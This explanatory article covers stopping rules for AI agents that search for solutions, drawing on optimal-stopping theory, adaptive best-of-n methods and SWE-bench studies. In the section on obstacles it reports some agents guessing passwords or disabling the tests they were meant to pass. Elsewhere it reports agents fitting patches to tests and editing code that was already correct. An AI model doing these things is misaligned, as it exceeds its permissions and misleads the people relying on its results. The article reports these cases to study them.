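# When an AI agent should stop searching and accept a result

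## What it means to stop a search and accept a result

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a code editor or a command line, and reads the result before picking the next. Many agents work by search. They produce a possible solution, check it, and then revise it, start another, or submit it. This procedure does not specify when to stop. An agent with money and time left can nearly always make another attempt, and it usually cannot find out for certain whether the solution it already has is right. Economists and statisticians studied versions of this problem long before language models existed, in settings such as house sales and clinical trials.

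An agent deciding whether to stop searching has to judge whether another attempt is worth the resources it would use, and whether the best solution so far is as good as it looks. The second judgment is difficult because an agent usually submits a solution when its score is high, and a high score can come from luck or a flaw in the check as well as from quality.

### A patch for a software fault

Suppose a function in a Python library crashes when given an empty list. An agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code. It searches the files, edits the function, runs tests, and can submit its edit, called a patch, at any time. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports, consists of tasks like this, and several of the most detailed studies of stopping in agents use it.

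Each patch is a *candidate*, or proposed solution; in other work a candidate might be an answer, a design or a statistical analysis. Its *true quality* is how good it is by the standard that matters. Here, that means it fixes the crash for everyone who might have met it and breaks nothing else. The agent cannot observe true quality, but it can run a *verifier*, a check that takes little time or effort and gives a score or a pass or fail. Here the verifier is the library's existing tests plus any that the agent writes. The *oracle* is the check that people accept as settling true quality, and it takes more time or effort to run. In SWE-bench the oracle is a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some of them failed because of the fault and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass.

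A check is called an oracle because of its role in the decision, and it can still be wrong. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) studies a protein-design task in which the verifier is ESMFold, a fast structure-prediction model, and the oracle is AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute. Both models' outputs are predictions about a protein. For *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Yang, Xue and colleagues replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of coding agents and scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests. Their original scoring overlooked changes that an agent had already marked for saving, which understated the share of solved tasks by up to 7 percentage points for some models.

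A *stopping rule* determines whether to stop or continue from what the agent has observed. Yang and colleagues test several on patches. "First pass" submits the patch the first time the agent's own tests pass. "Twice passed" submits it only after they pass twice in a row with the patch unchanged. A cap on the number of steps is also a stopping rule. "Submit the first patch that would pass the hidden tests" is not, because the agent doesn't have those test results; researchers use such a rule only in hindsight, to work out how much a real one could save. When to stop and what to submit are separate choices. Another rule in the study lets the run finish, then returns to the last patch that passed the agent's tests if the agent kept editing and the tests never passed again.

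*Held-out items* are evaluation items that played no part in choosing the candidate. The hidden tests are held out only as long as the agent learns nothing from them. If the agent could submit a patch, learn that it had failed and try again, the tests would influence its choice and become part of the *selection set*, the items whose scores decide which candidate the agent keeps.

### Continue, accept, give up or ask

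At every step, the agent can continue with another edit, another test or a new patch, or it can accept its current patch and submit it. It can also give up and submit nothing, or refer the problem to a person and explain what is blocking it.

Giving up is sometimes the right answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers correctly fixed a bug before giving an agent the original bug report. A good agent would try to reproduce the bug, see that it was gone and leave the code alone. Every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in only 40% of its runs.

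Part of the problem seems to be that agents do not treat doing nothing as allowed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested a prompt that told agents to check first that the fault was still there and to abstain if it was not. Correct abstention rose by 15.5 percentage points to 80.5% in one comparison, and by 28 points to 88.5% in another. Asking agents to reproduce the fault was not enough when the prompt did not mention that they could abstain.

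An agent sometimes meets an obstacle that only a person can remove. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took repair tasks that an agent could solve and added obstacles, such as making the source folder read-only and giving its ownership to the system administrator. An agent that has been denied an edit, looked up who owns the folder and failed to change the permissions has enough evidence to conclude that it needs outside help. When the obstacle called for such help, 98.6% of runs gathered sufficient evidence, but about a third continued until their 80 steps ran out. A few guessed at passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. When the researchers added a tool for calling a person and instructions that made it acceptable to leave a task unfinished, the share of runs that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

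An agent can also hand over a task too soon, such as after a temporary error that one retry would have cleared. Whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has already done. The agents' reports in this study almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had tested.

### Three ways to go wrong

An agent can stop too early and miss an improvement that was worth the extra search. It can also search for too long, or make a *false acceptance*, which means stopping with a candidate that the oracle would reject.

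There is plenty of evidence that agents search for too long. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after each step of an agent's run and later ran the hidden tests on every distinct version. In their main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch. In most of these steps, the agents were checking or reading more code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one.

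Some checking is necessary before an agent submits an edit, as Cim and colleagues point out, because the first edit is often wrong. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, solved only 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, but in only a little more than a third of all runs. An agent that always submitted its first edit would therefore be wrong nearly two times in three, and it would have no way of telling which times those were.

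Whether stopping sooner is a mistake depends on what the agent would have done with the extra time. In the runs that Yang and colleagues replayed, stopping after the agent's own tests had passed reduced the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points in one agent framework and 0.3 in another. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped.

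False acceptance can overlap with stopping too early, since the next edit might have repaired the patch. It can also happen after a very long search, when the agent finally finds a patch that passes the tests but is still wrong. It is the hardest of the errors to notice because a wrongly accepted patch looks like a success until someone runs the oracle, whereas overspending appears on the bill.

How much each error matters depends on the use. Yang and colleagues write the value of a run as

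λQ − cost,

where Q is 1 if the submitted patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it does not, and λ is the worth of a solved task in units of cost. On this formula a wrong patch and an empty one come out equal, apart from what the agent spent on them. That is reasonable for a benchmark. For a library that other people depend on, a wrong patch can be a good deal worse than none, and the formula would need another term for the damage.

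### Satisficing and its gaps

The rule "submit the first patch that passes" resembles a well-known strategy that the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best of all alternatives. In his simplified model, they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, search, and take the first satisfactory alternative they find. One of his examples is a house sale in which offers arrive one after another. The owner considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer above that price. This strategy is now called *satisficing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines it as considering options until one meets or exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the *aspiration level*.

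Simon describes two ways to set the level. The first, in an appendix to the paper, is to calculate the best price to hold out for. On any given day, this price equals what the owner can expect to get by refusing today's offers and continuing sensibly from tomorrow. (The reservation value, the score at which the expected gain from one more attempt equals its cost, rests on the same comparison.) This calculation requires almost complete knowledge of future offers, and an owner who knew that much would hardly need a shortcut. The second, more modest way is to start high and adjust as offers come in. The level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which Simon calls a vague principle.

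Lowering the standard as a search goes on suits selling a house better than writing a patch. A seller who accepts a lower price still gets money, but an agent that fails thirty times and then settles for a patch that passes most of the tests may end up with something useless. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review more than sixty years of research and find that how well satisficing works depends on the environment. It typically does worse than optimizing when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. It can do very well when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or the best action can't be computed. A coding agent probably falls between these cases, because its operator may know the price of a step and the usual success rate, but nobody can list all the ways a patch might be wrong.

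The other gap is that Simon's model takes the value of each outcome as given, just as the owner can read the value of a $16,000 offer off the page. Simon does allow for ignorance about what an alternative will lead to, and he remarks in passing that one does not know how well one likes cheese before eating it. But because the model treats values as known, he can write that a successful searcher is "certain that he cannot better his choice by securing additional information". His chess player, too, looks for positions that are *clearly* won, a check that may overlook good moves but rules out losing ones. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this standard, but software tests do not, because a wrong patch can pass them. With such tests, raising the aspiration level helps only as far as the score follows true quality, and satisficing offers no way of knowing how far that is.

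### Where a good score came from

How much a good score should reassure the agent depends on how the agent came by it. Three settings need separate treatment.

An agent can also mislead itself by checking one candidate repeatedly. Suppose the patch is instead meant to make the function faster, and timings vary from run to run. The agent times the old and new versions ten times each, finds the difference unclear, times them ten more, and stops as soon as the new version looks faster. Each check increases the probability that random variation will make a useless patch look useful at some point. Statisticians call it optional stopping when someone decides whether to stop collecting evidence by looking at the evidence so far. The agent needs a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when it checks. More timings of the same patch still bring the agent closer to the truth about that patch.

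Suppose an agent trying to fix a crash writes twenty patches independently and runs the same tests once on each. If all twenty are wrong, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With graded scores, the same selection produces the winner's curse, which is the expected excess of the best measured score over the true quality of the candidate that earned it. Running the tests again on the winner will not help if it passed because no test covers its mistake. The agent has to account for how many patches it tried, or check the winner on tests that weren't used to select it.

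**Candidates shaped by earlier scores.** Most coding agents instead read the error message and write the next patch in response. Suppose the first patch fails because the test expected zero for an empty list, so the agent returns zero. The next patch fails on a list with a missing value, so the agent handles that too. After six rounds, every test passes. The 5% figure no longer applies, because it described patches written without seeing the tests, and the agent wrote this one to pass them. The agent may have understood the fault, or it may have added a special case for each input the tests use, and a pass doesn't distinguish between the two.

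Hegazy and colleagues note that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when a search uses it repeatedly. Counting the attempts does not fix this, because six patches fitted to the tests can be more misleading than twenty independent ones. Each round also brings a new candidate, and so a new claim to test, so a method for testing one claim repeatedly cannot be applied unchanged. Hegazy and colleagues' procedure allows a candidate to depend on earlier scores in any way, but it needs a log of past runs that the oracle has already labelled.

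All of this can happen together. Under the twice-passed rule, the agent checks one patch a second time, but earlier failures have shaped that patch, and an operator may launch the agent five times and keep the best result. The second check protects against a test that passed by luck, but not against a patch that the agent has fitted to the tests, because that patch will pass again.

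## Weighing another attempt against its cost

Suppose for now that the verifier is accurate, so a candidate's score is its true quality. Each attempt uses money, time or computing power, and the agent cannot predict the score it will get. The agent can keep its best candidate so far and submit it at any time, so it only has to decide whether to make another attempt.

Let y be the best score so far, X the score of the next attempt and c its cost, in the same units as the scores. If X is higher than y, the agent gains X − y. If not, it keeps what it had and gains nothing. The expected gain is E[max(X − y, 0)], which shrinks as y rises, because a better candidate is harder to beat. At the reservation value z, this gain equals the cost:

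c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

An agent whose best score is below z should continue, and one that has reached z should stop.

Suppose each attempt costs 0.02 and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent holding a score of z gains only if the next score is above z. This has probability 1 − z, and the average gain is then (1 − z)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2. This equals the cost of an attempt when z = 0.8, which is the reservation value. One attempt in five scores above 0.8, so the agent makes five attempts on average, for a total cost of 0.10. The score it accepts averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. The net payoff equals the reservation value because an agent holding 0.8 does equally well on average by stopping, which yields 0.8, or by continuing.

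The agent only needs to look one attempt ahead. Its best score can't go down, so the expected gain from another attempt can't go up. If one more attempt isn't worth its cost now, no later attempt will be either. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision. About one run in nine makes ten attempts without scoring above 0.8, and the agent should then make an eleventh because the expected gain still exceeds the cost.

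A common alternative is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected best of n uniform scores is n/(n + 1). At a cost of 0.02 per attempt, the best choice is n = 6, which nets about 0.74. Best-of-n would need nine attempts to match the average score of 0.9 that the stopping rule reaches with an average of five.

Suppose a verifier either passes or fails each attempt, a pass is worth R, and each attempt costs c and passes with probability p. The reservation value is then R − c/p, and an agent with no result yet should keep trying as long as pR is more than c. If a repaired fault is worth $10 and an attempt costs $0.50, another attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 5%. If the agent knows p, a failed attempt doesn't change this calculation, so it should either make no attempts or continue until one passes.

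### Options with different costs and prospects

An agent can usually choose what to try next, such as making a small edit, attempting a rewrite or paying for a stronger model. Weitzman (1979) solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. His searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and the probabilities of the rewards inside, and the rewards are independent. She can open the boxes in any order, and when she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found.

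To solve the problem, Pandora uses the equation above to calculate a reservation value for each box, ignoring all the other boxes. She opens the box with the highest reservation value first, then the next highest, and stops when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

In Weitzman's example, a research department is choosing between two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Omega should come first, even though Alpha is cheaper, has the higher expected saving and can't fail completely.

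Without the delays and interest that Weitzman includes, alpha's reservation value solves 0.5(100 − z) = 15, which gives 70, and omega's solves 0.2(240 − z) = 20, which gives 140. If the department starts with alpha, it will always go on to pay for omega too, because even alpha's good result of 100 is below 140. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of succeeding and not having to pay for alpha. Starting with omega nets 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha. Delays and interest narrow the margin to 56.3 against 55.9, but starting with omega is still better. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains that the riskier box can be the better one to open first because of the information it gives about what to do next.

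A box's place in the order depends on the probability and size of the rewards above its reservation value. Rewards below that value have no effect. An agent may therefore do better to try a rewrite that usually fails before a small edit that reliably helps a little, as long as it can discard a failed rewrite. If every success is worth the same, the agent should first try the option with the highest probability of success per dollar.

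Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". His model leaves out parallel search, deadlines, boxes whose contents are related, and rewards that disappear if Pandora doesn't take them at once. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, finds that even a small change, letting the searcher take a box without opening it, can alter both the order in which boxes are opened and the stopping rule. The equivalent for a coding agent is submitting a patch without running the tests. If the agent has nothing left to try and would submit the patch whatever the tests showed, running them wastes money.

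### When a rejected candidate is gone for good

People often cite the *secretary problem* when discussing when to stop, but its assumptions are quite different from those of an AI agent's search. An employer interviews n applicants in random order and can only rank those seen so far. The employer must accept or reject each one on the spot and succeeds only by hiring the best. For large n, the best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% (1/e) and then hire the first applicant who is better than everyone before. This finds the best applicant about 37% of the time.

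An agent that saves its candidates doesn't need that strategy. If it is going to look at n candidates anyway, it can choose the best one at the end with certainty.

When an agent can't return to rejected candidates, it should also lower its standard as its attempts run out. Suppose again that scores are uniform and each attempt has a cost of 0.02, but now the number of attempts is limited and the agent must accept one candidate. With one attempt left, continuing is worth 0.5 − 0.02, so the agent should accept any score above 0.48. The threshold is about 0.60 with two attempts left and 0.66 with three, and it approaches 0.8 as the number grows. The standard of Simon's house seller falls in the same way. If the agent can return to earlier candidates, the threshold stays at 0.8 until the attempts run out.

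A coding agent that keeps editing a single working copy makes it needlessly hard to return to earlier versions, much like the employer who cannot go back to a rejected candidate. For example, Cim and colleagues observed runs in which an agent broke its own correct patch. Saving each version takes almost no effort and lets the agent go back to an earlier one.

### Searching without knowing the odds

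So far the agent has known how likely each score is. Usually it has to learn this during the search, so each result is both a candidate to accept and evidence about how further attempts might score.

Repeated failures can justify giving up when the agent doesn't know its success rate. Suppose it is again working on the $10 fault at $0.50 per attempt, and initially treats every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k failures in a row, it estimates the chance that the next attempt passes as 1/(k + 2). This estimate falls to the break-even point of 5% after 18 failures, and the agent should then stop. Looking one attempt ahead is again enough, because a success ends the search and a failure can only lower the estimate.

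When an agent learns about a task from graded scores, the best policy may be to accept a low score and reject a higher one, which no single threshold can describe. Suppose that on some tasks every attempt scores 0.5, while on others an attempt scores 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability. An agent that sees 0.5 should stop, because another attempt would score the same. An agent that sees 0.6 should continue, because the next attempt adds 0.2 on average. However, *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) finds that reservation prices, which are thresholds for accepting a result, remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

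The more practical danger is a bad early estimate. If the first few scores happen to be close together, the agent may conclude that all attempts score about the same and stop just before a much better one. When the odds are unknown, a stopping rule has to account for how few scores the agent has seen.

### Two adaptive rules for language models

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each response from a language model as a box, with all boxes of the same kind. The reward is the score given by a *reward model*, a model trained to score responses. Because the agent does not know the distribution of scores, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the reservation value, a number the true reservation value probably does not exceed. It stops when its best score reaches that bound. With only a few scores, the bound is high, so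 the agent continues. The bound falls toward the true value as scores accumulate.

Reward models use very different scales for different prompts, so the rule also has to convert the scores. It works as follows:

1. Generate responses and score them until there is a minimum number of scores.
2. Take the exponential of each score and fit an exponential distribution to those above the median, since low scores don't affect the reservation value.
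3. Use a cautious version of that fit to estimate the 99th percentile of scores for this prompt. This is the benchmark, κ.
4. Convert the best score so far, v, to an acceptance rate, min(2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ), 1). This stands for the chance that a user would accept the response. A response at the benchmark gets 1, one a point below it gets 0.54, and one two points below gets 0.24.
5. Calculate the reservation value of the acceptance rate from an optimistic version of the fit. Stop if the best response has reached it, and otherwise generate another response and repeat from step 2.

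A simpler variant leaves cost out of the calculation and stops when the best response reaches a target acceptance rate set by the user. The main reported saving, 15% to 35%, comes from this variant.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the rules on 100 prompts from each of two collections, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for every combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. For each prompt and target, they found the fixed n that reached the same average acceptance rate. For targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive rule needed 15% to 35% fewer responses, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. This comparison is fairly demanding because the fixed n is tuned to each prompt, which nobody could do in advance. In the uniform example, where the agent knows the distribution, five attempts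 achieved the same result as nine, a saving of 44%. The measured savings look plausible next to that, since the rule also has to use attempts to learn the distribution. When both methods used the same number of responses, the adaptive rule found the better response in a little over 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, counting ties as half.

The theory behind the rule covers fewer cases than the tests. Kalayci and colleagues prove a bound on how far the rule can fall short of Weitzman's rule with full knowledge. They work out this bound for exponentially distributed scores, where the shortfall is at most the average score of one attempt, up to constant and logarithmic factors, provided the confidence bounds hold. They note that no rule can do well on every distribution, so some assumption about the shape of the scores is unavoidable. The proof applies less directly to the practical version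 because that version estimates its benchmark from the same scores.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Its rule starts with three responses, the fewest that give usable estimates under its neutral prior. It then calculates how many standard deviations the best score lies above the estimated mean, and looks up the value of continuing in a table prepared in advance. The table accounts for everything the agent might still learn before reaching a maximum number of responses, not just what it might learn from the next one. The agent stops when the tabulated value is no more than the cost of another response divided by the estimated standard deviation. To keep a few terrible responses from distorting the estimates, the rule replaces extremely low scores with the current mean.

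The version with known odds shows roughly what to expect. If an attempt costs a tenth of a standard deviation, the reservation value is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the search takes between five and six attempts on average. If the scores are twice as spread out at the same cost, the reservation value rises to about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the search takes between nine and ten attempts. The rule therefore leads to more attempts on prompts where the model's responses vary a lot.

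Wan and colleagues measured accuracy on 120 problems from three mathematics collections (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023). They also used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, where the measure is how often a judge prefers the response to a reference answer. Their main baseline always draws 32 responses. These are the results with the larger of their two reward models:

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy with 32 | Accuracy with BEACON | Average responses | AlpacaEval: win rate with 32 | Win rate with BEACON | Average responses |
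|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

The abstract reports savings of up to 80% with quality maintained. In the table, savings are about half for the smallest model and 76% to 88% for the other two, and quality drops slightly in every row. On 120 problems, a gap of about one percentage point is only one or two problems in a single run. Qwen's drop of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval is harder to dismiss as noise.

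The baselines are too different for a direct comparison between these savings and the smaller ones that Kalayci and colleagues report. Thirty-two responses is a generous fixed budget for a model that does well with five, and a smaller fixed number would have captured part of the saving. Wan and colleagues also compare the methods at equal average numbers of responses, and BEACON still does better. They also tried rules that stop when the model's answers agree with one another, though answers that agree can still be wrong. On the mathematics problems, one of these rules needed only 5.2 responses with the LLaMA model but reached just 27.8% accuracy.

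The user has to set the cost, and the results depend heavily on it. In one calibration, raising the cost from 0.01 to 0.10 reduced the average number of responses from 28.4 to 12.8 and accuracy from 54.2% to 52.9%. Raising it to 0.50 reduced them to 4.1 and 47.8%. The cost is measured in reward-model points, so someone has to decide how much money a point is worth before the rule can be called economic.

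Both rules also work best when responses are generated one at a time, which makes users wait. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, argue that this is impractical on servers that can generate many responses at once, since it is rarely worth doubling the wait to halve the computing. BEACON can work in batches. In one test, batches of four made it 2.3 times faster and raised the average number of responses from 15.8 to 17.2. Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches. After the first, the agent uses its best score and the time the batch took to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it.

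They also replace each score with its percentile among all the responses the model might give to that prompt. Any continuous distribution of scores then becomes uniform between 0 and 1, as in the example at the start of this section. Suppose the best of the first four responses is at the 70th percentile, or 0.70. Four more would raise the best score by 0.13 on average and cost 0.08 at 0.02 each, so a second batch is worthwhile if the penalty for the extra wait is less than about 0.05. If the first batch was slow, the agent predicts that the second would be slow too, so it stops.

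The agent can't see the true percentiles, so it must predict them from other prompts. A percentile scale also gives a move from the 50th to the 60th the same value as one from the 90th to the 100th, and a user may not value them equally. In simulations by Jacobson and colleagues, the method saved at least as much as rules with a fixed threshold, and more when waiting times varied widely.

### When one attempt says something about the next

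The responses in these studies are independent draws, but in many searches one result helps predict others. An engineer tuning a machine-learning model, for example, expects similar settings to give similar results. *Bayesian optimization*, a standard method for such searches, fits a probability model to the trials so far and uses it to predict, with some uncertainty, how every untested setting would perform.

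*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies Weitzman's rule to this case. After each trial, the agent updates the model and stops if no untested setting's expected improvement exceeds the cost of testing it. This is the same as giving each untested setting a reservation value and stopping when the best result so far is at least as good as every reservation value. The agent recalculates these values after every trial, whereas those of Pandora's boxes stay fixed.

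To apply the rule, someone has to put performance and cost in the same units. Xie and colleagues give the example of a user who would spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy, which makes one second worth 0.00001 of accuracy.

When the rule is paired with either of two matching methods for choosing the next trial, the expected total of costs and shortfall from the best possible result is provably no higher than if the agent had stopped after its first trial. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof that the rule stops at the best moment, and it depends on the probability model being right. It is still more than many existing rules achieve, since several did worse than immediate stopping in the experiments.

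Xie and colleagues tested the rule on 35 model-tuning tasks and on three tasks of choosing a neural network's size. It did well on about three-quarters of the tuning tasks. It did worse mainly on small datasets and on two of the three network tasks, where they suspect the probability model fitted badly. Because the model's estimates fluctuate early on, they prohibited stopping during the first 20 trials. An agent that can run only ten trials would not benefit from the rule with that restriction.

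### Paying to think

An agent also spends money on steps that don't produce a new candidate, such as reasoning for longer, reading another file or comparing two patches it already has. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general way to value such steps, which they called the *value of computation*. It is the expected value of the action the agent would choose after the computation, minus the value of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of the time. A computation that could not change the agent's choice has a negative value because it still takes time.

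Calculating the value of every possible sequence of computations is usually infeasible, so the natural shortcut is to evaluate one step at a time and stop when no single step's expected benefit justifies the resources it uses. This can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose it has a safe patch worth 0.6 and a more ambitious one worth 1 if two assumptions are both true and 0 otherwise. Each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, and checking one subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. Even if the agent checks one assumption and it holds, the ambitious patch is worth only 0.5 on average, so the agent would still submit the safe one. A single check therefore appears worthless because it can't change the agent's choice.

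Checking both assumptions is worthwhile. Both hold a quarter of the time, and the agent then gains 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.1. The expected cost is only 0.03, because the agent makes the second check only if the first succeeds. This trap does not arise in the basic search problem, where every attempt gives a finished candidate that the agent can use at once. The trap is common in debugging, where several clues may be useless until the agent puts them together. One remedy is to compare expected gain and cost for sensible groups of steps as well as for single steps.

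Working out whether a computation is worth running is itself a computation. An agent could ask whether that is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end, and it can't settle the whole series by calculating more. Designers avoid this regress by fixing the decision procedure at some level and making it so quick to run that the agent gains nothing by asking whether to run it. BEACON's designers, for example, do the hard calculation once and put the results in a table, so the agent only looks up a number. Kalayci and colleagues calculate their threshold during the search, but this takes less than a hundredth of a second, which is negligible next to the time needed to generate a response.

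The cost of deciding whether to stop is not negligible when an agent writes out its reasoning. If an attempt costs 0.02 and deliberating adds 0.005 each time, the total cost per attempt is 0.025. In the uniform example, this lowers both the reservation value and the net payoff from 0.8 to about 0.78. A fixed threshold that is slightly wrong could easily do better than deliberating carefully after every attempt.

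### Stopping after a run without improvement

Many people use a simpler rule and stop after m attempts in a row fail to beat the best score. This requires no calculation and no knowledge of the cost of an attempt or the distribution of scores. Xie and colleagues use it as one of their baselines, with m = 5, and observe that such rules can stop too early or continue needlessly.

The uniform example shows how much the simplicity can cost:

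| Rule, with uniform scores and a cost of 0.02 | Average attempts | Average best score | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-6 | 6.0 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Stop after 3 attempts without improvement | 6.3 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Stop after 5 attempts without improvement | 9.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Even with m set to three, its best value here, the rule does slightly worse than drawing six candidates and stopping. This is because it depends only on whether each score beat the previous best, not on how high the scores are. When attempts are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the pattern of improvements is unrelated to how high the best score is. The rule therefore amounts to best-of-n with a random n, which does worse on average than a fixed n because each extra attempt adds less than the one before.

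An agent using m = 3 stops after three consecutive attempts that don't improve on its best score. If it scores 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25, it stops and accepts 0.30, although the expected gain from another attempt is about twelve times its cost. If it scores 0.97 on its first attempt, it still makes at least three more. Changing the cost of an attempt would not change either decision.

The rule looks much better when the verifier gives only a pass or a fail. The best policy for the $10 fault, stopping after 18 failures, was a rule of this kind, with m calculated from the cost and the agent's initial uncertainty. When each attempt builds on the last, a long run of failures may also mean that the agent has run out of ideas. How many failures to tolerate then depends on how often similar searches have recovered after a long run of them, which an agent can learn only from records of past searches.

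## Correcting the best score for having been selected

The stopping rules so far treat a candidate's score as its true quality. Most scores are estimates, because a verifier runs a limited number of test items and a different set would give a somewhat different score. Even when every candidate's score is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true quality on average, the highest score is usually too high.

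Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, proved this for any number of candidates. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short version of the proof. Let q(i) be the true quality of candidate i and V(i) its unbiased score. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Then

V(w) − q(w) ≥ V(w) − q(b) ≥ V(b) − q(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because no candidate is truly better than b, and the right-hand one because no candidate scores higher than w. Which candidate is b doesn't depend on the scores, so V(b) − q(b) is zero on average. Therefore, the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true quality, and higher whenever another candidate can outscore b by luck.

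The expected excess of the best score over the selected candidate's true quality grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are all equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, this excess is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three candidates, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

### Sixteen equally good prompts

Suppose an agent writes 16 prompts for a classification task, and each would classify 70% of cases correctly in the long run. The agent tests each prompt on its own random sample of 100 items. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so luck alone should raise the best score to about 78%.

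Suppose the agent stops as soon as a prompt scores at least 78%. A single prompt has only a 4.8% chance of doing so, but there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 16 will. An agent with no limit on attempts would eventually find one, after 21 prompts on average, and the prompt it accepted would still be right 70% of the time. If the agent tested 32 prompts instead of 16, the expected best score would rise to 79.5%. An agent that weighs each attempt against the resources it uses would mistake that rise for a real improvement and might run the extra tests to get it.

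The optimizer's curse is weaker when candidates differ in true quality, because the best one is then more likely to get the highest score. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates evenly spaced in true quality, replacing earlier ones that a simulation error had made too low. When neighbouring candidates are one standard deviation of score error apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the selected candidate's score exceeds its true quality by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 originally published. At two standard deviations apart, the average excess is 0.21, not 0.05.

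Errors that candidates share do not add to the curse. Suppose two equally good candidates are each as likely to score too high as too low by some fixed amount. If their errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks it. If their errors always match, the score it picks is too high only half the time, and the average error is zero. Testing every candidate on the same items reduces the curse somewhat, because an easy set of items raises all the scores together.

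### Shrinking scores towards a prior mean

To correct for selection, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a *prior*, a probability distribution for how good candidates were likely to be before anyone tested them. Suppose true quality varies normally around a mean m with standard deviation s, and score errors have standard deviation e. The best estimate of the true quality of a candidate that scores V is

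m + h(V − m), where h = s²/(s² + e²).

Here h is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Because h is less than 1, the formula pulls every score towards the mean, which statisticians call *shrinkage*.

Suppose the true accuracies of the 16 prompts vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the noise. Then h is ½. The best score would average 81.4%, and the prompt with that score would have a true accuracy of 75.7% on average. Moving the score halfway back to 70% gives 75.7%, so the correction removes the whole bias. If all the prompts are equally good, s and h are both zero, and the estimate is 70% whatever the best score is.

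This works because the estimate is already the average true accuracy of candidates with a given score. Among prompts that score 80%, true accuracy averages 75%, and choosing a prompt because it scored 80% doesn't change that average.

Shrinkage affects when the agent should stop. If h is ½, an agent that wants a prompt with a true accuracy of 78% should keep searching until one scores 86%. It should also expect a smaller gain from another attempt, because shrunk scores are half as spread out as raw ones.

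Shrinkage leaves the candidates in the same order if every score is equally noisy, but it can reorder them when the agent has tested some more thoroughly than others. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. One prompt scores 80% on 20 items and another scores 76% on 500. Shrinkage reduces the 80% to about 72% and the 76% to about 75%, so the agent should choose the prompt tested on 500 items.

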